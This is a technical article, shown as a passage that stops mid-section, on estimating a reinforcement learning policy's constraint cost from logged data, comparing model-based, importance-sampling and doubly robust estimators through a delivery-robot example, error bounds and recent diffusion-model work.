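# Doubly robust and model-based estimates of a policy's constraint cost from logged data

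## What is estimated, and the two basic ways to estimate it

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a decision rule would perform, using data that a different rule produced. It is needed when trying the new rule could do harm. Before adopting a new dosing rule, for example, a hospital needs a rough idea of how many overdoses it would cause, and has years of records of what its physicians prescribed and how the patients fared. The same problem arises with robots, cars and industrial plants. Often the question is whether the average number of collisions, overdoses or emergency stops would stay below an agreed limit.

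There are two basic ways to estimate a new rule's cost from old data. The first fits a model of the system to the data and computes what the rule would cost in that model. The estimate is steady, but if the model is wrong in a way that affects the estimate, more data will not correct it. The second reweights the data to resemble data from the new rule, which gives an estimate that is right on average but often very noisy. Doubly robust estimators combine the two. Statisticians developed them in the 1990s, and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of how to learn sequences of decisions from experience) adopted them in the 2010s. In safety work, the worry is that a combined estimate may look precise but still contain the model's error, so that a rule that breaks the limit appears to keep it.

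### The constrained decision problem

In reinforcement learning, a system at step $t$ is in a state $s_t$ (for example, a robot's position and surroundings, or a patient's chart). The decision-maker takes an action $a_t$, and the system moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The usual theory assigns a reward to each step. Safe reinforcement learning also assigns a cost $c_t$, which is logged with the reward and counts unwanted events, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

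The quantity to estimate is the expected total cost of running the policy for an episode of $H$ steps:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}c_t\right]$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later costs count for less; with $\gamma=1$, $J$ is the plain expected sum. The constraint is $J(\pi)\le d$, where $d$ is the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) sets out this problem, a constrained Markov decision process, with an infinite discounted sum and any number of costs, each with its own limit. Other papers use a finite horizon. The choice matters little for estimation, because a finite horizon on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps approximates the infinite sum with a bounded error, as *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) points out.

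*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses DSRL, a benchmark of simulated robots whose logs record a cost at every step. The paper sets limits of 20 per episode for locomotion tasks with a speed restriction and 25 for navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah, one of the locomotion tasks, a policy that imitates all of the logged behaviour has a cost of 106. Haroon and Fleming could measure this by running the policy in the simulator, but off-policy evaluation is for cases where running the policy is not allowed.

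Because $J$ is an average, a policy can keep it under the limit while still taking isolated unsafe actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to prevent these with a separate check at run time. The constraint also assumes a written cost function that captures the harm, and estimators of $J$ use the logged cost without testing whether it does. Haroon and Fleming think writing down such a cost is the real difficulty, and their method is for cases where people can say which of two short clips looks safer but cannot supply a trustworthy cost function.

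In the offline setting, the evaluator has only a fixed dataset of $n$ trajectories, collected under a behaviour policy $\pi_b$. Each trajectory records states, actions and costs. The evaluator wants to know $J(\pi)$, the cost of a target policy $\pi$, but averaging the logged costs estimates $J(\pi_b)$. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task as a counterfactual query, which asks what would happen if the actions differed from those in the data. Standard machine learning handles such queries badly because it assumes that the data a predictor is used on has the same distribution as its training data.

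### A delivery robot at a crossing

For example, a delivery robot can go either fast or slow at each street crossing. An emergency stop has a constraint cost of 1, and the limit is 0.10 stops per crossing.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an emergency stop | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Behaviour policy's probability of this speed | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Target policy's probability of this speed | 0.50 | 0.50 |

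The behaviour policy's true cost is $0.1\times0.20+0.9\times0.02=0.038$, well below the limit. The target policy's true cost is $0.5\times0.20+0.5\times0.02=0.11$, which slightly violates the constraint. Each crossing is a one-step episode, so this is a contextual bandit, the simplest case of the general problem.

The evaluator knows how often each policy goes fast, since those rates are design choices, but does not know the probability of a stop at each speed. The evaluator has to estimate those two probabilities from a log of the behaviour policy. On average, a log of 1,000 crossings will contain 100 fast crossings with 20 stops and 900 slow crossings with 18 stops.

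### The model-based estimate

A cost model is anything learned that predicts future cost. It can be a model of the system's dynamics, which the evaluator then simulates, or a function fitted directly to the cost-to-go, the expected cost from now on under the target policy. Cost-to-go has two forms: $Q(s,a)$ is its value after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is its value before the policy has drawn an action. The Bellman equations connect them, with $s'$ for the next state and $V=0$ once the episode is over:

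$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[c+\gamma V(s')\mid s,a\right],\qquad V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

A hat marks the model's version. The model-based estimate is the predicted cost-to-go averaged over the logged starting states:

$$\hat J_{\text{model}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat V\!\left(s_1^{(i)}\right)$$

Many papers call this the direct method. Jiang and Li call it a regression estimator, and Thomas and Brunskill (2016) call it the approximate-model estimator in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*.

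The model-based estimate has low variance because every logged step helps to fit the model and no single step can dominate the result. Jiang and Li note that its bias is also negligible if the model can represent each state exactly and every state-action pair appears often enough in the log. In most real problems, however, many pairs never occur in the data, so the model has to generalise, and the true system may lie outside the set of models being fitted. The error from this misspecification remains however much data there is, and the data generally do not reveal its size. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) adds that the training data come from the behaviour policy and may cover regions that are irrelevant to the target policy.

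Suppose the robot's cost model leaves out speed and predicts a single stop rate for all crossings. The best-fitting rate is the overall stop rate in the log, which is 0.038 on average. Since the prediction does not depend on the action, $\hat V$ is the same for every policy. The model-based estimate is therefore 0.038 for both the behaviour policy and the target policy. This is correct for the behaviour policy, but the target policy's true cost is almost three times as high.

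### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs no model of the system. The idea is to count a logged cost more heavily if the target policy would have taken the logged actions more often than the behaviour policy did, and less heavily if it would have taken them less often. The importance weight for one step, and for the first $t$ steps together, is

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \rho_{1:t}=\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_t$$

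The whole-trajectory estimate multiplies each trajectory's total cost by its full weight and averages:

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_{1:H}^{(i)}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}c_t^{(i)}$$

Two lines show why this is right on average. Write $p_\pi(\tau)$ for the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under policy $\pi$, $C(\tau)$ for its total cost and $\mu$ for the distribution of starting states. Then

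$$\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}=\frac{\mu(s_1)\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\mu(s_1)\prod_t\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}=\rho_{1:H}$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\rho_{1:H}\,C(\tau)\right]=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,C(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,C(\tau)=J(\pi)$$

In the first line, the unknown transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, leaving only the policies' action probabilities.

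The argument requires three conditions. First, the evaluator must know the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions, because estimating them from the log reintroduces bias. Second, the target policy must not depend on the data used in the estimate, so a policy trained on a log must be evaluated on separate data. Third, the behaviour policy must cover the target policy, meaning that it gives some probability to every action the target policy might take. Thomas and Brunskill remark that this typically rules out deterministic behaviour policies. If the robot's behaviour policy had always gone slow, for example, the log would contain no fast crossings to reweight, each slow crossing would have a weight of 0.5, and the estimate would average $0.5\times0.02=0.01$. Actions missing from the log add nothing to the sum, and because costs are never negative, the estimate comes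 out too low.

A simple refinement reduces the noise. The cost at step $t$ cannot depend on actions taken later, and the later weights average to 1 whatever has happened so far, so they can go. What remains is the step-wise estimate, also called per-decision importance sampling:

$$\hat J_{\text{step}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_{1:t}^{(i)}\,c_t^{(i)}$$

The step-wise version is unbiased under the same conditions. But costs late in an episode are still multiplied by a product of many ratios, and Jiang and Li warn that even this version's variance easily grows exponentially with the horizon. For example, if we treat ten of the robot's crossings in a row as one trajectory, the full weight still averages 1, but its square averages about 27,000. The weight is largest when all ten crossings are fast, which happens once in ten billion trajectories under the behaviour policy.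 It is then $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million.

For a single crossing, the weights are moderate, at $0.5/0.1=5$ for fast and $0.5/0.9=0.556$ for slow. In the average log of 1,000 crossings, the 20 stops at fast speed count five times each and the 18 at slow speed count 0.556 times each. The total is 110 weighted stops, or 0.11 per crossing, which is the target policy's true cost. The calculation requires no assumption about why the robot stops.

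### Bias, variance and consistency

An estimate depends on the dataset, and another month of logging would have given another number. An estimator's bias is the difference between its average over all the datasets that might have arisen and the true value, $\mathbb{E}[\hat J]-J$. Its variance is the expected squared distance from its own average, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. For an average over $n$ independent trajectories the standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The mean squared error combines the two kinds of error:

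$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat J-J)^2\right]=\text{variance}+\text{bias}^2$$

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow without limit. A biased estimator can still be consistent if its bias shrinks to zero as the data grow. Thomas and Brunskill argue that consistency is more desirable than unbiasedness when the aim is a small mean squared error, because accepting a little bias can greatly reduce variance.

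For the robot, one weighted cost has a variance of about $25\times0.02+0.309\times0.018-0.11^2\approx0.49$. With 1,000 crossings, the standard error of importance sampling is $\sqrt{0.49/1000}\approx0.022$. The model-based estimate has a standard error of only 0.006, but it also has a bias of $-0.072$, which does not shrink as the log grows. The table below compares the two estimates for logs of increasing size. Its last two columns give the probability of a false pass, a verdict that the constraint is satisfied when the true cost exceeds the limit. Here, an estimate of 0.10 or less is a false pass.

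| Crossings in the log | Root mean squared error, model | Root mean squared error, importance sampling | False pass, model | False pass, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.099 | 99% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.072 | 0.022 | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 100,000 | 0.072 | 0.002 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

With 50 crossings the model has the smaller mean squared error, and it keeps that advantage up to nearly 90. Someone choosing an estimator by mean squared error would therefore pick the model, and would almost certainly approve a policy that breaks the limit. Importance sampling is also unreliable with so few crossings. Even at 1,000, its estimate falls below the limit about one time in three, because the true cost is less than half a standard error above the limit. But anyone can compute that standard error from the log and see that the estimate is imprecise, whereas the model's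 small standard error doesn't reveal its bias.

### Why errors about cost are not symmetric

Suppose a policy's true constraint cost is 0.11 and the limit lies between 0.08 and 0.11. Mean squared error treats estimates of 0.08 and 0.14 as equally bad, but the first would lead engineers to deploy a violating policy, while the second would lead them to reject it correctly. Overestimates can also do harm. If the true cost is 0.08 and the estimate is 0.11, the engineers would reject a good policy, but they can collect more data and try again.

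Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, a method for learning constrained policies from fixed datasets, explain that errors in estimated reward may be tolerable as long as the better actions still rank higher, since the learner mostly needs the order. A constraint compares the estimated cost with a fixed number, so its absolute value matters. When they applied the limit to the plain cost estimate, the resulting policies could violate the constraint once deployed, so they constrained an upper bound on the cost instead. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids off-policy evaluation of the constraint altogether, on the grounds that it is too unstable.

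The usual scores for estimators do not distinguish overestimates from underestimates. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto et al., 2023) gives a toy example in which two estimators evaluate the same candidate policies by reward. One undervalues some of the good policies, and the other overvalues some of the bad ones. Both have a mean squared error of 11.3 and a rank correlation with the truth of 0.413, and both rank the best policy first. However, the second estimator's top three include worse policies, which would then go into live trials. When estimating cost, the corresponding error is to underestimate the cost of a bad policy.

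There is also reason to expect errors in the dangerous direction more often than chance would suggest. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared learned cost-to-go with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy, for two standard constrained learning algorithms. The learned values were consistently too low during training. Their explanation is a selection effect. An algorithm that tries to bring cost down looks for actions with low estimated cost, and among noisy estimates the lowest tend to be those that err downward:

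$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a\left(Q(s,a)+\varepsilon_a\right)\right]\le\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where the $\varepsilon_a$ are errors with mean zero. Their experiments concern learning with live interaction, but the inequality does not depend on that. A target policy that somebody optimised against a cost model is likely to favour exactly the actions whose cost the model understates.

How lopsided the outcome can be is clear from an experiment by Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*. They simulated a film recommender from real ratings, with 800 films that the behaviour policy could show and 200 new ones that it never did. The safety requirement was a floor on reward: a new policy should do better than the old one. They trained 210 policies with each of two learning methods and judged every policy on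 50,000 fresh logged recommendations. The model-based check passed every unsafe policy in both groups. Importance sampling passed 10% of the unsafe policies in one group and 32% in the other, and it wrongly rejected 78% and 42% of the acceptable ones. (The paper labels a false pass a Type II error; *SCOPE-RL* (2023), a software library for off-policy evaluation, labels it Type I, so published error rates need a careful look before anyone compares them.)

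Missing coverage partly explains the many wrongful rejections. Films that the behaviour policy never showed add nothing to the weighted average, so a policy that recommends them looks worse than it is, and a test against a reward floor becomes too strict. When the test compares a cost with an upper limit, the same gap makes it too lenient, as it would for the robot that had never gone fast.

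## Predicting cost by simulating the new policy in a learned model

A learned dynamics model avoids the two main weaknesses of importance sampling, which are actions missing from the log and unstable weights over long episodes. The model predicts the probability of every next state and the expected cost of every action, so an evaluator can use it to simulate the target policy for a whole episode, although these predictions may be wrong.

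### Fitting the model and running the policy in it

The procedure has four steps.

1. Cut the logged trajectories into single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a cost and the next state.
2. Choose a model class and fit two functions to the transitions: $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state and $\hat c(s,a)$ for the expected cost. If episodes can end early, fit a rule for when they end as well.
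3. Take a logged starting state, draw an action from the target policy, draw the next state from $\hat P$, record the predicted cost, and continue until the episode ends. The result is a rollout, a simulated trajectory.
4. Generate $M$ rollouts and average their total costs:

$$\hat J_{\text{model}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\,\hat c\!\left(s_t^{(m)},a_t^{(m)}\right)$$

This average approximates the model-based estimate defined earlier. More rollouts reduce the random error from simulation but not the errors in the fitted model.

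The model can be a table of counts, a linear regression or a neural network, and this choice determines what it predicts for state-action pairs missing from the log. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) used a table for a task in which an underpowered car must get up a hill, and they assumed that the car stayed where it was whenever the log had no data. Each step before the goal loses a point of reward, so this assumption made policies look worse than they were. With a collision cost, it would make policies look better than they were, because a simulated robot that stays in place doesn't hit anything.

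When the model class is right, a learned model can be far more accurate than importance sampling. If the delivery robot makes ten crossings in a row and no crossing affects the next, a model with speed as an input needs only two stop rates from the log. It predicts $10\times0.11=1.1$ stops on average, and with 1,000 logged crossings the standard error is about 0.2. Whole-trajectory importance sampling would treat the same log as only 100 trajectories, with the extreme weights described earlier. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a similar example with one state and two actions. Importance sampling does badly there because it ignores that all the action sequences pass through the same state.

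### Fitting the cost-to-go directly

An evaluator can also skip the simulation and fit the cost-to-go by repeated regression. This method, fitted Q evaluation, starts from $\hat Q_0=0$. In round $k$ it computes a target for each logged transition $i$ and fits a new function to the targets:

$$y_i=c_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s'_i)\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s'_i,a'),\qquad \hat Q_k=\arg\min_{f}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

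Here $N$ is the number of transitions, and $f$ ranges over a chosen class of functions, such as neural networks of a given size. The first round predicts the immediate cost, the second predicts the cost of the next two steps, and so on. Every state in the calculation comes from the log, but the actions $a'$ come from the target policy, so the method must still extrapolate when the log contains few of them.

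Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced fitted Q evaluation as a way to check constraints. Their algorithm assigns a weight to constraint cost, learns a policy from the log using that weight, estimates the policy's constraint cost by fitted Q evaluation, and then adjusts the weight. They also tested the estimator separately on two simulated tasks. One was an 8-by-8 grid with 5,000 logged trajectories, where stepping into a hole had a cost of 1 and the limit was 0.1. The other was a racing game with about 94,000 transitions recorded as images, and costs for braking and for distance from the middle of the lane. For one policy in each task, they estimated the constraint cost from random subsets of the data, 30 times for each subset size. On the grid, fitted Q evaluation was about as accurate as the doubly robust estimators. In the racing game, it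 was much more accurate than both those estimators and step-wise importance sampling.

Le and colleagues' error bound depends on the amount of data, a coverage coefficient and the inherent Bellman error. The coverage coefficient grows when the target policy leads to states and actions that are rare in the log. The inherent Bellman error measures how far a regression target can lie outside the function class. It is zero only if the class contains the exact result of every update; containing the true cost-to-go is not enough. The bound multiplies this error by roughly $2/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ and perfect coverage, an inherent error of 0.001 allows an error of about 2 cost units however large the log is. Le and colleagues note that nobody can estimate the inherent error in general, and they set it to zero in their guarantee that the learned policy satisfies its constraints.

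With a complete table of states and actions, fitting a dynamics model is a special case of fitted Q evaluation, as Jiang and Xie point out. The two methods differ once they have to generalise. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Voloshin, Le and colleagues ran 33 estimators in eight environments and found that none was best overall. Fitted dynamics models did well in small tabular problems with plenty of data, but they were among the worst direct methods when states were images. The researchers attribute this to transition functions being harder to fit accurately than cost-to-go functions, and to their errors compounding over long horizons. Fitted Q evaluation was often the best direct method. But in an Atari driving game with 1,000 steps per episode, no direct method clearly beat the plain average of the logged returns, which does not depend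 on the target policy.

### How one-step errors compound

In a rollout, each simulated state is the input for the next prediction, so a small error at one step carries into later steps. After enough steps, the simulation may reach states that neither policy would visit in reality, where the model has no training data.

The classic result on this, the simulation lemma, bounds the total error. Suppose that costs lie between 0 and 1, that the model predicts them correctly, and that its next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$ in total (the sum of the absolute differences). Then

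$$\left|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\right|\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Errors in the predicted cost matter less because their effect grows only in proportion to the horizon, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. The survey gives the quadratic growth as the reason some methods limit rollouts to fewer than ten steps.

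The classic bound overstates how fast errors accumulate. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$ it allows an error of 99, when the largest possible total cost is 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to the usual proof, which charges the model for misplacing new probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. They follow the overlap between the true and the simulated distribution of states. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon/2$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ is left after $t$ steps. The resulting bound is

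$$\left|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\right|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

which is about 50 for the same numbers.

Lobel and Parr construct a two-state system that reaches this bound, so no smaller bound is possible under these assumptions. In terms of cost, their example could be a machine with a permanent fault that costs 1 at every step. The learned model gives the machine a 1% chance per step of recovering, after which it costs nothing. Over 100 steps without discounting, the true cost is 100 and the model predicts 63.4. The model assigns 99% probability to what actually happens at each step, yet it underestimates the total cost by more than a third. If the cost limit were 70, the policy would wrongly appear to meet it.

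### The exact gap, along the real path and along the simulated path

These bounds come from an exact formula for the gap between true and predicted cost. The formula has two forms, and both are needed later because importance-weighted corrections estimate one and uncertainty penalties bound the other. The derivation treats the step number as part of the state because the cost-to-go in a finite episode depends on how many steps are left.

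The real-path form uses the residual, which compares a prediction with what happened one step later:

$$\delta_t=c_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$$

Run the target policy in the real system and add up the discounted residuals. Their expected sum is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\delta_t\right]=J(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(\gamma^{t}\hat V(s_{t+1})-\gamma^{t-1}\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)\right]$$

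The target policy draws $a_t$, so $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ averages to $\hat V(s_t)$. Each $\gamma^t\hat V(s_{t+1})$ then cancels against the matching term of the next step. Only $-\hat V(s_1)$ remains, because $\hat V$ is zero after the last step. Therefore

$$J(\pi)-\mathbb{E}\left[\hat V(s_1)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\delta_t\right]$$

The left side is the true cost minus the predicted cost. The derivation does not depend on how $\hat Q$ was obtained, so it also holds for a $\hat Q$ from fitted Q evaluation or even a guess.

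For a dynamics model, *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) reaches the same result by a different route. Follow the real system for $j$ steps and the model from then on. Raising $j$ by one changes a single transition, and the changes add up to the whole gap as $j$ runs from zero to the end of the episode. This route also makes clear what a residual contains on average. Write $P$ and $\hat P$ below an expectation to mark where the next state comes from, and $c(s,a)$ for the true expected cost. The expected residual at $(s,a)$ is then

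$$c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)+\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\hat V(s')\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[\hat V(s')\right]\right)$$

This is the model's one-step error in the cost plus its one-step error in the next state, valued by the model's own cost-to-go.

Nothing in the argument depends on which of the two systems is the real one. Exchanging them gives the simulated-path form:

$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\Big(c(s_t,a_t)-\hat c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')]\right)\Big)\right]$$

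This form follows a trajectory simulated in the learned model and uses the true cost-to-go $V$ to measure the model's errors. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) state it for rewards as the telescoping lemma in *MOPO*, a method for learning policies from fixed data. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) uses it for policies that take patients off mechanical heart support.

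In the faulty machine example, both forms sum to the same gap of 36.6 but divide it differently across the steps. The machine is always faulty along the real path, and the expected residual is 1% of the model's remaining cost, so it starts at 0.63 and falls to zero at the last step. Along the simulated path, the first error is 1% of the true remaining cost, or 0.99, and later errors count for less because the simulated machine has often already recovered.

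An evaluator can calculate each residual from the observed cost, the observed next state and the model's predictions for the current and next states. The only obstacle is that the behaviour policy produced the logged path, and importance weights can correct for that. Doubly robust estimators therefore add weighted residuals to the model's prediction.

With the simulated-path form, the evaluator can generate as many paths as needed but knows neither $P$ nor $V$. It can still bound each term. If the cost-to-go never exceeds $V_{\max}$, an error in the next-state distribution can shift the average cost-to-go by at most $V_{\max}$ times the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the true one, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Yu and colleagues subtract a multiple of an estimated model error from the reward at each step, and for a constraint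 one would add it to the cost. The penalised result is a true bound only if the estimated error is at least as large as the real one everywhere, and in their experiments they estimate it with a heuristic.

### A bound on the bias, and its constant

Both forms involve unknown quantities, so neither gives the size of the bias directly. Hanna and colleagues derive a bound in terms of a quantity closer to what people already measure when they train a model, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and the learned transitions:

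$$\epsilon(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\log\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat P(s'\mid s,a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it becomes large when the model gives low probability to something that often happens. The divergence between whole trajectories is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the path of the target policy. Importance weights turn this into an average over the log:

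$$D=\epsilon_0+\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\rho_{1:t}\,\epsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the divergence between the true and the modelled starting states. With a known cost function and a cost of at most $c_{\max}$ per step, their result is

$$\left|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\le2\sqrt2\,H\,c_{\max}\sqrt{D}$$

The constant is four times larger than it has to be. The proof relies on Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance in terms of the divergence. Hanna and colleagues use it in the form $\sqrt{2D}$, while the usual form is $\sqrt{D/2}$, half as large. They lose another factor of two by not using the fact that total cost lies between 0 and $Hc_{\max}$, which means that two distributions over trajectories can differ in expected cost by at most $Hc_{\max}$ times their total variation distance. With both improvements the bound becomes

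$$\left|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\le H\,c_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac12 D}$$

With a horizon of 100, a cost of at most 1 per step and a total divergence of 0.02 (about 0.0002 per transition), the bound allows an error of $100\times\sqrt{0.01}=10$ cost units (the published constant would give 40). An error of about this size occurs if the first transition leads to a permanent fault half of the time, the fault costs 1 at each of the 99 remaining steps, and the model gives the fault a 40% chance. The divergence is then 0.0204, and the model understates the cost by 9.9 units. For many other models, the bound is far larger than the actual error. In a version of the faulty machine where the same total divergence is spread evenly over the episode, the error is about 1 unit.

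The divergence alone is not enough to tell which of these cases applies. If the limit is 25, a margin of 10 would reject every policy with a predicted cost above 15. Hanna and colleagues consider the bound too loose to subtract from an estimate, and they use it to identify settings where a model is likely to be biased.

The bound is still a good guide to checking a model because of the weights inside $D$. The usual check measures prediction error on held-out transitions, but a plain average of that error reflects the model's accuracy in the situations the behaviour policy visits. The bias depends on accuracy in those the target policy visits, so Hanna and colleagues recommend giving the held-out errors importance weights. The true transition probabilities are unknown, but the average negative log-likelihood (the log loss) can stand in for the divergence. It equals the divergence plus a term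 for the system's randomness, which is the same for all models.

On a large set of held-out crossings by the delivery robot, the model that leaves out speed has an average log loss of 0.16 and a model that includes speed has 0.14, a gap that looks small enough to ignore. With importance weights, the losses are 0.39 and 0.30, and the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.09. Both losses rise because fast crossings are harder to predict, so the gap between the models is more informative than the size of either loss. Over long episodes, the weights $\rho_{1:t}$ make this check as noisy as importance sampling, and it depends on the same conditions.

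### Longer predictions with diffusion models

One way to limit compounding errors is to predict several steps at once. Many widely used models still predict one or a few steps at a time and reach long horizons by feeding predictions back in, according to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026). The main alternative in recent work on off-policy evaluation is the diffusion model, a neural network that gradually turns random noise into a realistic sample, which can be a whole stretch of trajectory.

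*STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model on short pieces of logged trajectories. To evaluate a policy, it generates pieces that each start from the last state of the one before, and joins them into a full episode. Pieces of eight steps worked best. The paper compares the method with a one-step model, diffusion over whole trajectories, and earlier estimators. The table gives the logarithm of the root mean squared error for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, so lower values are better.

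| Steps per episode | One-step model | Whole-trajectory diffusion | STITCH-OPE | Fitted Q evaluation | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.66 | −3.65 | −4.34 | −2.23 | −3.49 |
| 512 | −2.17 | −2.30 | −2.65 | −0.99 | −1.65 |
| 1,000 | −1.24 | −1.45 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −1.14 |

STITCH-OPE has the smallest error at every horizon, but its error grows quickly as the horizon gets longer, and its advantage over the one-step model is smaller at 1,000 steps than at 128. Fitted Q evaluation comes last, although it did better than dynamics models in the study by Voloshin and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that Hopper's state is a short list of positions and speeds, which is much easier to predict than an image. The ranking evidently depends on the task, since whole-trajectory diffusion had a smaller error than STITCH-OPE on HalfCheetah, another simulated robot.

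The model learns from the behaviour policy's trajectories, so its samples have to be steered towards the target policy. Goli and colleagues raise the probability of actions that the target policy favours and lower the probability of those that the behaviour policy favours, which imitates an importance weight. They apply the second adjustment only in part, because omitting it leaves the samples too close to the logged behaviour and applying it in full can produce impossible trajectories. If the behaviour policy was the safer of the two, any remaining bias towards it would make the estimated cost too low. Goli and colleagues also warn that the estimates become biased when the target policy often takes actions that are absent from the log.

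Two other results concern policy learning and measure how well the learned policy performs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a diffusion model whose simulations could run for 31 steps without making the resulting policies worse. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. They train several models, stop a rollout when the models' predictions differ too much, and use a fitted value for the rest of the episode. Short rollouts made their learned values far too optimistic, because more of each estimate came from the fitted value. Neither result shows how accurately a long rollout would predict the cost of a given policy.

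*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that act over many turns, for example by shopping on a website. Such an agent has to read each observation before it can choose an action, so the learned model generates one complete observation per turn instead of the whole trajectory at once. In six comparisons, the rank correlation between estimated and true performance averaged 0.82, compared with 0.48 for weighted importance sampling, the best of the older estimators. The confidence intervals are wide, and five of the six comparisons had only five policies each, most of them made by mixing random actions into the same agent.

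Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rank correlation does not measure whether the estimated values are right, that errors can still build up from turn to turn, and that they have no bound on the total error. An evaluator could therefore use the method to decide which agents to test first, but not to decide whether an agent's cost is below a fixed limit. The estimates may also be biased towards the logged behaviour, because the behaviour policy is unknown in their setting and they steer generation by the target policy's probabilities alone. Goli and colleagues found this bias when generation was steered that way.

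## How a wrong cost model makes a violated constraint look satisfied

An inaccurate cost model still classifies a policy correctly if the predicted and true costs are on the same side of the limit. The delivery robot's target policy causes 0.11 emergency stops per crossing against a limit of 0.10, so a model that understates its cost by just 0.01 makes the policy appear to satisfy the constraint. Such errors can come from the model's inputs, gaps in the log, the way an algorithm learns cost-to-go, the choice of policy, or the cost labels.

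### A missing input

The robot's cost model, which omits speed, predicts 0.038 stops per crossing for every policy, so the target policy appears to stay well within the limit. More data makes this wrong answer look more certain. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.050 with 1,000 logged crossings and 0.039 with 100,000. Neither interval accounts for the error from using one rate for both speeds.

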